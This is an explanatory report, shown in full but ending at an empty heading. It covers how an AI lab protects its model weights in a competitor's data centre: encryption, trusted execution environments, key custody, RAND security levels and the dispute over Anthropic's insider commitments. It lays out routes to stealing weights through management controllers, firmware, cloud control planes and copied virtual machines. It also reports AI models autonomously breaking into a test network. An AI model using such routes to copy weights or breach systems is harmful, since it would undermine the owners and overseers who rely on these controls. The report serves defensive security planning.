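# Protecting a frontier model's weights in a competitor's data centre: tenant isolation, encryption and key custody

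## What a lab exposes when it runs its model on a rival's machines

AI companies increasingly run their most capable models in rivals' data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and, since May 2026, from SpaceX. All four train their own large models. In this report, the lab, or tenant, is the company that trained the model and rents the machines, and the host is the company that owns or operates the data centre. Of everything the lab puts on the host's machines, it has most reason to protect the model's weights.

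### What weights are

A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by stored numbers called weights to predict the next fragment of text. Finding good values for the weights, which is called training, is slow and expensive. Once training ends, the weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model. The lab cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can use it without paying the lab or going through its filters and monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes.

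The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs. Each weight commonly takes one or two bytes, depending on the precision the lab chooses, so a model with a trillion weights fills one to two terabytes. A data centre can easily transfer that much data, and a single large consumer hard drive can hold several copies.

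A lab that runs its model on a rival's machines exposes the model's architecture as well as its weights. Most leading labs keep the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the multiplications, confidential, and a competitor could learn from it without running the stolen model. A competitor is also unusually well placed to use what it steals. An ordinary thief with two terabytes of weights would still need a cluster of expensive chips and people who know how to run a model on it, while a host that trains its own models already has both.

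### Why the weights must be decrypted to be useful

Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. To produce each fragment of text, the chips multiply numbers derived from the user's request by the weights. With ordinary encryption, the weights must be decrypted first or the results are meaningless. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, and so treated full decryption as a requirement.

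Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a drive, data in transit is moving over a network, and data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it. Ordinary encryption, the kind that protects a laptop's disk or a banking website, covers data at rest and in transit but not data in use.

The gap is easiest to see by following one copy of a model onto a rented server:

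1. The lab sends the encrypted files over an encrypted connection, and they arrive on the host's storage still encrypted.
2. When the server starts, the lab's software obtains the key and decrypts the files in the memory of the main processor.
3. The software passes the weights to the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the multiplying. It spreads them over many chips, because no single one can hold a model of this size.
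4. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory, decrypted, for as long as the service runs.

The last step matters most because the decrypted weights stay in memory for days or weeks at a stretch. Reloading terabytes for each request would make the service too slow to use. An Nvidia H100, one of the chips at Colossus, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion weights at one byte each need at least thirteen of them, or in practice two servers of eight. A cluster of 220,000 such chips therefore has room for more than ten thousand copies of the model. Real deployments spread each copy across more chips to leave memory for users' requests, but the lab still has to protect thousands of decrypted copies at once, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

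Encryption at rest is still worth having because it protects weights on stolen or discarded drives and in stored copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a careless backup can undo every protection around the running model. But a lab that reports only that its weights are "encrypted" on a host's machines has not explained how they are protected while the model runs, which is the harder problem.

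### The layers of a data centre, and who controls them

Whether anyone at the host can reach those decrypted copies depends on what the host controls. The host normally owns most of the data centre's physical infrastructure and software, even when the lab has rented every machine in the building.

| Layer | What it is | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Halls, power, cooling, doors, cameras | The host, or a landlord from whom the host rents |
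| Server | The physical machine, with its processors, accelerators and drives | The host, whose technicians replace failed parts |
| Management controller | A small separate computer inside the server (a BMC), through which operators power the machine, monitor it and rewrite its firmware | The host |
| Firmware | Low-level software on the server's chips, which runs before anything else starts | Manufacturers write it; the host usually installs and updates it |
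| Hypervisor | Software that divides one server into several virtual machines | The host; absent where the lab rents whole servers |
| Operating system | The software that runs programs and allots them memory | The lab, on virtual machines or whole servers; the host, where the host runs the model as its own service |
| Network | Switches and cables between servers and to the outside | The host runs the equipment; the lab can encrypt much of what it sends |
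| Accelerator memory | The fast memory that holds the decrypted weights | The lab's software, subject to the layers beneath it |

Each layer of a server's stack can generally read or alter the layers above it. An operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs, and a hypervisor can read the memory of the operating systems above it. Firmware starts before the hypervisor and can tamper with it, and a management controller can replace the firmware. So a lab may hold the only administrator password to its operating system and still depend on several layers that it does not run. Renting whole servers, known as bare metal, removes the hypervisor but not the management controller or the firmware.

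The network does not fit neatly into this order because it runs beside the servers, not beneath them. Traffic leaving the building is easy to encrypt. The very fast links between accelerators are harder to encrypt, and they carry a good deal of sensitive traffic because each copy of a large model spans many chips.

Beyond the physical stack, large clouds have what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the control plane, the administrative interfaces through which a provider's operators can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services, including their security policies. An operator who cannot log in to the lab's machine may still be able to change the rules that protect it.

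### Three parties and four devices

The arrangement involves the lab, the host and the lab's users, who are the people and companies whose requests the model answers. In the scheme that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out, the lab wants to keep its weights and architecture from the host and the users, and the users want to keep their prompts and the model's answers from the lab and the host. The host wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see any of this. Protecting the weights and protecting the prompts are separate problems with separate designs, although weights and prompts are held in the same accelerator memory and some of the same hardware protects both.

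A host that competes with the lab still has a commercial reason to prove that it can't read its tenants' models, because tenants pay well and would leave if it read them. Unlike a neutral host, it also has a competitive reason to read the lab's weights. The technical measures are the same in both cases, but the lab can rely less on a competitor's good intentions and has to ask more often what would happen without them.

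Four pieces of machinery recur in every serious attempt to do that:

- A **key service** (KMS, for key management service) stores encryption keys and grants or refuses requests to decrypt with them.
- A **hardware security module** (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.
- A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the operating system, the hypervisor and the host's operators cannot read.
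- **Attestation** is a statement, bearing the hardware's own cryptographic signature, of which hardware, firmware and software are running.

A lab can set its key service to release the key for the weights only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running the approved software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Computing inside an attested TEE is called confidential computing, and it is meant to protect data while it is in use, which ordinary encryption does not do.

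### The central case: Anthropic at Colossus

xAI, Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to power its own Grok models (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*). SpaceX has since acquired xAI. On 6 May 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would take the whole site. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) listed the chips as H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s. Neither company's announcement explained who would administer the servers or how Anthropic would protect its weights on them.

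SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up, according to the prospectus passage reproduced in Willison (2026). The agreements covered Colossus 1 and also Colossus 2, the larger and newer site, where SpaceX was then training Grok 5. By the final prospectus of 12 June, the combined capacity was about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor newsletter that compared the two companies' filings.

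The deal then grew again. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic put its spending with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Cape Fear Advisors quote a monthly figure of about $3.1 billion, roughly two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The total could be lower, since either company can end the agreements on notice after an initial period.

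The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic wanted the capacity chiefly for inference for Claude's subscribers. Inference alone requires many decrypted copies of the finished weights. Training would put other secrets at risk too, such as the training code and data. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, so the host's own model-builders have little reason to be there, but at Colossus 2 it shares the site with the host's Grok work, and engineers who build a competing model have everyday reasons to be near the equipment.

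Anthropic needed computing capacity and SpaceX had idle chips, so neither company entered the deal for security reasons. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but saw usage and revenue grow at an eightyfold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. A lab that needs a third of a gigawatt within the month is poorly placed to insist on the strictest security terms, though the negotiation was private and Anthropic may have secured better terms than its position suggests.

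### Other labs, other hosts

SpaceX rents computing capacity to more than one rival, including Google, which itself hosts Anthropic. Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* that Reflection AI, a smaller lab, is paying $150 million a month through 2029.

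The older, more familiar cases involve hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies. OpenAI ran for years almost entirely on Microsoft's Azure and had added Oracle, Google and Amazon by the end of 2025.

| Host | Leading labs among its tenants | Does the host build competing models? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI | Yes: Grok |
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes: Gemini |
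| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes: Nova |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes: the MAI models |
| Oracle | OpenAI | No frontier model of its own |

The rivalry is sharper in some rows than in others. Grok and Gemini compete directly with Claude and with OpenAI's GPT models. Amazon and Microsoft have built large businesses selling other labs' models alongside their own, so each would damage one of its own product lines by driving a tenant away. Oracle is the only host here without a rival model that stolen weights could improve, though its staff could still steal them.

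SpaceX now ranks with the hyperscalers among Anthropic's hosts by dollar value. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus put its commitments at $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh's (2026) October summary in *AI*. Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that all three companies have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic nonetheless warned prospective shareholders that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might "gain insight" into its operations that could inform their competitive strategies. The second risk concerns business information, which a host learns from how much capacity its tenant orders, even if the weights are encrypted.

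Spreading the work over several hosts reduces a lab's dependence on any one of them. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to distribute its workloads across different clouds and makes of chip. But this also makes the weights harder to keep secret, because a model that runs at four hosts can be stolen from any of them, and is only as secure as it is at the least careful one.

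Leaving its competitors' data centres doesn't fully solve the problem for a lab. Anthropic is arranging its own data centres under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, with lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners will secure the sites and power and manage the buildings day to day, so other companies' staff will still work near the machines, though not staff of a company with a rival model.

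For any of these arrangements, a lab has to establish who can read the weights where they are unencrypted in memory or on links, who can decrypt them by holding the keys or getting the key service to use them, and who can stop the service. These need not be the same people. For example, a host that can't read the weights or access any key might still be able to stop the service by cutting the power.

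## Deciding which of the host's people to defend against

No lab can defend equally well against everyone who might reach its weights in a host's data centre. A measure that stops a technician who replaces failed drives may do nothing against an executive who can order a copy, and vice versa. Before the lab chooses equipment or contract terms, it has to decide which attackers it will build defences against and which it will leave to deterrence. Security engineers call the written record of this decision a threat model.

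### Six possible attackers

| Attacker | Access at the start | What they could take | What deters or hinders them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who breaks into the host | None, until a stolen password or a software flaw provides some | Whatever the captured account can reach | The host's own defences; prosecution, if they live within its reach |
| Another tenant | A legitimate account with the same host | Weights in storage or memory, if the barriers between customers fail | Loss of the account; lawsuits; separate hardware |
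| Technician with rack access | Hands on the servers, drives and cables | Drives and, with skill and time, the contents of memory | Cameras, escorts, searches, dismissal, prosecution |
| Cloud administrator | Remote control of many machines and of the rules that protect them | Copies of storage or of whole virtual machines | Logs, approval by a second person, dismissal, prosecution |
| Executive who orders a copy | Authority over the technicians, the administrators and the logs | A complete copy, with the staff and chips to use it | Lost tenants, lawsuits, employees who refuse or talk |
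| State that compels or infiltrates the host | Legal orders, or its own agents on the host's staff | A complete copy, perhaps without the management's knowledge | Diplomatic cost; a design that leaves the host nothing to hand over |

Large hosts suffer break-ins. The American research institute RAND (2024) catalogued 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* and found real cases of the great majority. It cites Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that took trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and the hacking group Lapsus$, which stole source code from Microsoft. An outsider who takes over an administrator's account has the administrator's powers, so defences against the host's own staff also limit what an intruder can do.

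The other tenants may be rivals too, as Google is at SpaceX. A lab that rents whole servers shares no processor or memory with these tenants, so they can mainly attack only the network and the host's administrative systems.

Technicians usually have fewer privileges than administrators, but they have physical access to the machines. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A technician might act out of greed or resentment, or on someone else's behalf. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to get help from inside. An administrator can reach far more machines without entering the building, but normally leaves a record in the logs.

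The host and the lab both want to guard against all of these people, so the host's cameras, logs and approval rules also protect the lab. They offer much less protection against an executive, who can tell staff to switch off a camera or alter a log. For the same reason, a host's security certificates are useful evidence about the risk from its technicians but weak evidence about the risk from its management.

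But an executive would need engineers to copy the weights and get them running, and any engineer may refuse or go to a journalist. The host also couldn't openly sell a stolen copy of Claude. It would gain more by studying the architecture, or by training its own model on the stolen model's answers, and the lab would struggle to detect either.

A state can resemble several of the other attackers. If it infiltrates the host, the lab faces a professionally trained and supported technician or administrator. If it compels the host, the threat is similar to the executive's order, except that the management may be unwilling and the law may forbid it to warn anyone. RAND cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that a lab will find security much harder where the intelligence services operate against companies in their own country.

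### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels are the usual measure of how well model weights are protected. RAND researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then assessed how feasible each method of theft was for each class. A system meets a level if it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

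| Level | Attackers it should stop | Requirements that affect a hosted lab |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers using untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights, mostly in guarded cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keys held in a key service; a standard cloud data centre meets the physical requirements |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | No machines shared with other organisations; guarding by the lab or a specialist firm, not the building's owner; two independent layers of defence |
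| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; at least a separate room for the lab's hardware; a physical cap on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the few most capable states | Weights kept on an isolated network or inside purpose-built tamper-resistant devices; eight independent layers |

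The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are informed guesses about what would work, and no one has shown that a system built to them withstands those states.

Confidential computing enters at SL4, and RAND attaches three conditions to it:

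1. The trusted execution environment (TEE) has to resist physical attack. Without this, a technician with the right equipment could defeat it.
2. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and never leave it. An administrator who controls a key service elsewhere then has no key to take.
3. The TEE may run only signed code that the lab has specified and auditors have examined in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the answer, and must have no way to output the weights or the key.

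RAND added "when available" to the requirement because, in mid-2024, confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack and was not ready for production. RAND's experts still overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights. Researchers have since published physical attacks on several kinds of trusted execution environment.

For models in public use at SL5, RAND proposed a device that did not yet exist, similar to a hardware security module (HSM) but able to run a model. It would hold the weights themselves, rather than only keys as an ordinary HSM does, in a tamperproof enclosure, and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The hardware would enforce those limits, so a forged software signature could not remove them. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected labs to need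 help from national security agencies to reach it.

A rival host is hard to place on this scale. RAND combines an attacker's money, skill and existing access into a single rank, and its examples put industrial espionage at SL3. But a host that builds frontier models has excellent engineers and also owns the building, while several of RAND's requirements assume that the lab controls physical access. At SL4 the lab must never allow third parties near the protected machines, which it can't promise if the host's technicians replace failed parts. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not reach SL4, though a more customised arrangement might. Leasing a whole site, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1, provides the separate room, but the lab still has to negotiate who enters it. A lab that wants to stop the host's management should plan for something close to SL4 rather than SL3.

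### The dispute over Anthropic's security commitment

In November 2025, Anthropic faced a public challenge over whether it had promised to protect its model weights from its hosts' management. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it handles catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, required a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its more capable models. The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably not keeping that commitment.

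A lab's weights, Habryka wrote in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), are at most as secure as its compute providers. The argument has five premises:

1. Anthropic committed itself to protection against corporate espionage teams, which the policy lists among the attackers in scope.
2. Anthropic sends its weights to many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
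3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its espionage team would have practically unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. None of the policy's exceptions covers such a team.

The second premise rests on Claude's availability in many of these clouds' regions. This is good evidence that the weights are in the companies' data centres, but it doesn't show exactly how many data centres hold them, because a cloud can answer a request from a different region. In support of the third premise, Habryka suggested that staff could edit access logs or redirect a new installation of the model to a different machine. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras or tamper-proof entry records, and would struggle to confirm that the host's could be trusted.

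The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least direct support. Habryka cited the white paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which describes protections that most data centres lack, and inferred that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too. Another participant objected that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, could access customers' data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Neither side could cite a test on the machines that run Claude.

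#### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a host could not extract the weights even with support from senior executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders" and that this addressed the concern.

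Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. His main worry about models at this level was individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think theft by a host added much to that risk.

The two replies are compatible only if the host's people count as insiders. In that case, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 everywhere, as Clinton said, without protecting against an Amazon executive, because ASL-3 was never meant to do so.

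#### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

The policy's security standard, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints in full, distinguishes two kinds of insider. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders but left sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope. It did not say whose employees could be insiders, and participants in the dispute read the term in three ways.

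Habryka reads "insiders" as Anthropic's own staff. The text supports this, since the definitions are in a footnote to the words "internal employees" and the document covers hosts elsewhere. It lists attacks on cloud providers as supply-chain attacks, and it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including their own protections against insiders. On this reading, an espionage team at Google would be an outside attacker and in scope.

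A broader reading includes anyone with access to the machines, whoever employs them. Karnofsky first defended something like this, citing guidance from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. This reading puts the host's technicians, administrators and probably its executives out of scope, so Anthropic would have broken no promise about them. But the promise would then exclude most of the people at a host who are able to steal anything. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that fewer people met the definition outside Anthropic than inside it.

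Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking colleagues he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. This definition of a sophisticated insider is the most natural one, but it undermines the defence because hardly anyone at a host has permission to handle a tenant's weights. The exception therefore no longer covers the technician or the executive, and both are back in scope. Karnofsky answered that such people would probably find the weights quite difficult to extract, though he was not confident of it.

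Anthropic might have done better to rely on another exception in the policy, which excluded roughly ten non-state organisations with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks using zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Habryka dismissed this exception because the theft would not need zero-days and a list that included Amazon and Google would run well past ten. But the exception depends on what an organisation is capable of, whatever method it uses, and Google employs some of the world's best-known finders of zero-days. Google and Microsoft arguably belonged on the list, though Anthropic's staff did not make this argument in the exchange.

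Habryka had the better case on the wording. Whether a host could have extracted the weights remains unsettled, because Anthropic and its hosts keep the relevant security arrangements private. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he had long thought its security commitments unrealistically ambitious. He suggested, in order of preference, an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word from "insider", or at least a clear definition. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version.

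Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to keep dangerous capabilities, especially help with biological weapons, away from people who lack them. A company that already trains frontier models would gain few such capabilities by stealing another model, but it may gain a great deal commercially. A lab could therefore comply fully with its safety policy and still have no protection against the theft that would hurt its business most.

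#### How likely is an attempt?

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Both figures are personal guesses, not based on any record of similar cases. A lab shouldn't multiply them, since a company that had decided to steal a model could also assemble the people to do it. If the 6% annual chance held steady, the chance over a three-year lease would be about 17%.

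In an exchange on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more if the theft were discovered than it could gain, and that executives could go to prison. Habryka answered with an example in which 30% of a host's market value depended on having the best model, theft raised its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of discovery was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would pay financially unless discovery cost the company more than 30% of its value. He thought theft was a poor bet at the time but could become attractive within months. He also cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what seemed to him a smaller gain.

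Habryka made these estimates before Anthropic became SpaceX's tenant, and they don't transfer easily to SpaceX. Grok competes more closely with Claude, which gives SpaceX a stronger motive to steal the weights, but by doing so it would risk losing most of Anthropic's payments. The payments deter theft only while they continue, so the temptation is greatest near the end of a lease or after the two companies have fallen out.

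### What later versions changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, whose development Karnofsky led. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security protections as a commitment that holds whatever its competitors do. It moved RAND's SL4 to a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it will strive to advance but does not promise to follow alone. It also promised to match a competitor's more effective protections where it can do so at similar cost, and published a roadmap of non-binding goals, including ambitious security research projects.

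The important change for a lab's hosts is the move of SL4, because SL4 is the first level at which RAND asks for confidential computing. Anthropic may still build such protection, but it has no firm public commitment to do so. Williams and Freund report no new definition of "insider" and no exception for compute providers.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently with version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, according to its list of versions (2026). Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to two capability thresholds and to the coverage, redaction and review of risk reports. None of these changes concerns the security of weights at a host.

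Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Two of Anthropic's hosts are among those that describe attackers mainly by strength. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND levels for its capability thresholds, and xAI's 2025 framework aims to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. A rival host's management is also a non-state actor, but it already controls the building. A measure of attackers' strength alone doesn't show whether a framework's protections cover such an insider.

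### AI makes break-ins cheaper

Outsiders have become more dangerous since RAND and Anthropic wrote these documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test network, Zero Energy, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had given it stronger security controls and had not deliberately planted any way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and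 its median cost was $168.

Conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A well-run host watches its network and would have a chance to interrupt an intrusion. Even so, the result weakens an assumption behind RAND's levels, that only attackers with a lot of money and expertise can carry out a sophisticated intrusion. If a model can supply the expertise for a few hundred dollars, a criminal group that RAND would have placed at SL2 in 2024 may now attack at SL3 or above. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the ranges, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

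As AI makes intrusion easier, the host's administrative network, which the lab doesn't run and can't patch, becomes a likelier route to the weights. The host's less skilled employees also become more capable, because a technician who could never have written an attack on a management controller may be able to get one from a model. AI is much less help in getting past a locked door or into a sealed chip, so physical barriers and hardware-held keys keep more of their value than software defences do.

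### Writing the threat model down

A usable threat model for a hosted lab can fit on a few pages. The lab's security team can write it in seven steps:

1. List every place where decrypted weights will exist, and every key or account that could decrypt a copy. Include backups, test machines and the links between accelerators.
2. For each place, list the jobs at the host that can reach it, physically or remotely, and the managers who can give those people orders. Use job titles, because "insider" leads to the argument that Anthropic had with Habryka. Ask the host how many people hold each job, and write down a high estimate if it won't answer.
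3. Go through the six attackers above. For each one, record the motive, the access and the most that they could take, assuming that they have the help of a current AI model.
4. Name the measure that would stop or expose each attacker, and who operates it. If the host's management can switch a measure off, don't count it as a defence against the management.
5. Compare the result with the lab's public commitments. If a policy promises protection against corporate espionage, either the defences have to cover the host or the policy has to state that they don't.
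6. Set the events that reopen the document, such as a new host, a more capable model, a change in the host's ownership, the approaching end of a lease or a jump in AI hacking ability.
7. List the attackers that the lab has decided to accept, with the reason and the name of the executive who agreed.

The last step, listing the attackers whose risk the lab accepts, is the easiest to leave vague. An entry might read: "The host's management could extract the weights by attacking a running server. We have no technical defence against this, and rely on the threat of lost revenue and reputation to deter them." A lab that rents from a rival will often need an entry like this until it has TEEs that resist physical attack. It will almost certainly have to accept the risk from the most capable states too, since RAND's SL5 depends on devices that no one had built when RAND described them. Individual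 technicians, administrators and other tenants don't belong on the list, because a lab can defend against them with measures that hosts already sell.

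## Choosing who operates the servers and the service

The number of a host's employees who can reach a lab's weights depends heavily on who runs the servers and who runs the model on them. A lab has four main options. It can give the model to the host to run as one of the host's own services. It can run the model itself on virtual machines rented from the host. It can rent whole servers or a whole building. Or it can put its own machines in rented space. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine several of these options, sometimes for the same model.

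### A service that the host runs

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude and to OpenAI's GPT models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* sets out how a model gets there:

1. The lab delivers its model to AWS.
2. AWS copies the lab's inference and training software into a Model Deployment Account, a walled-off set of cloud resources with its own permissions. AWS keeps one such account per lab in every region where Bedrock operates.
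3. The Bedrock team owns and operates the account. The lab has no access to it.

Anthropic can't enter the accounts that run Claude on Bedrock. This protects Bedrock's customers by keeping their prompts and Claude's answers from Anthropic, but it also shuts out the owner of the weights and leaves a competitor in control of them. AWS mentions copying the software but not the weights. The model can't run without the weights, so AWS's systems must be able to decrypt a copy wherever they serve the model. Anthropic can't log in to see who has opened the files or to delete them.

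AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes Bedrock's design as "zero operator access", meaning that AWS staff can't see the data. This promise covers customers' data, so a lab would want a separate one about its weights. The promise also has exceptions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read those that automated filters flag.

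None of this traffic goes to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. An earlier version of the guide described a setting for sharing traffic with the model's maker, which certain models required. The setting still exists but no longer shares traffic. The lab's lack of access matters for protecting the weights too, because a customer can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lab that never sees the traffic has to rely on the host, here a competitor, to notice this.

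Google sells Claude in a similar way on its Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. For Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's latest GPT models, Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and its employees may assess those its filters flag. Unlike AWS, Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share this data with Anthropic.

The host also controls whether the service runs. AWS and Google can both suspend a customer's access, and Google sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, as Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* notes. Google could therefore keep running a copy of a model after Anthropic has retired that model on its own platform.

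### A lab-run service on the host's virtual machines

A lab can instead rent virtual machines, accelerators and storage, and build its own service on top. Its staff then have administrator rights inside the machines. They load the weights, update the software, see the prompts and can delete everything when the lab leaves.

The host still runs the hypervisor and the control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a host could limit its own operators by not installing control programs inside the tenant's virtual machines and by restricting who may use the control plane. If the host only leaves out the control programs, an operator who can't log in to a machine may still be able to copy it, including its disks. Whether the copy is readable depends on who holds the encryption keys.

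Claude works differently in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, than in Bedrock. Anthropic operates the service even when it runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. When it does, Anthropic keeps stored prompts on Azure, including those flagged for its staff to review, and sends out only operational data such as filter scores and billing records. Anthropic describes the machines only as Azure infrastructure, so they may be virtual machines or whole servers.

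Product names do not reliably indicate who runs a model. In Claude Platform on AWS, for example, AWS provides only the login, access controls and billing, and the model may run outside AWS. Anthropic's product page for Claude on Google Cloud lists one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

| Product | Who runs the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
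| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure, possibly outside AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft | Azure |

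Even "Anthropic's infrastructure" may be in a competitor's data centre.

### A lab-run service on whole servers

When a lab rents whole servers, the host's remote administrators lose access to the hypervisor, their easiest route to the weights, but usually keep access to the management controllers and firmware. Leasing the whole building also removes other tenants. But the lab then needs engineers who can keep thousands of servers running without the host's usual tools.

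Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 probably belongs here, but public sources don't confirm this. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which could cover virtual machines or bare metal.

Under any lab-run arrangement, either company can shut the service down. The lab can stop its own software and erase the weights. The host can cut the power immediately, whatever the contract allows. Ending the agreements lawfully would take SpaceX longer, because either side must give 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors' reading of Anthropic's amended prospectus, puts the earliest date for giving notice at January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

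### The lab's own machines in rented space

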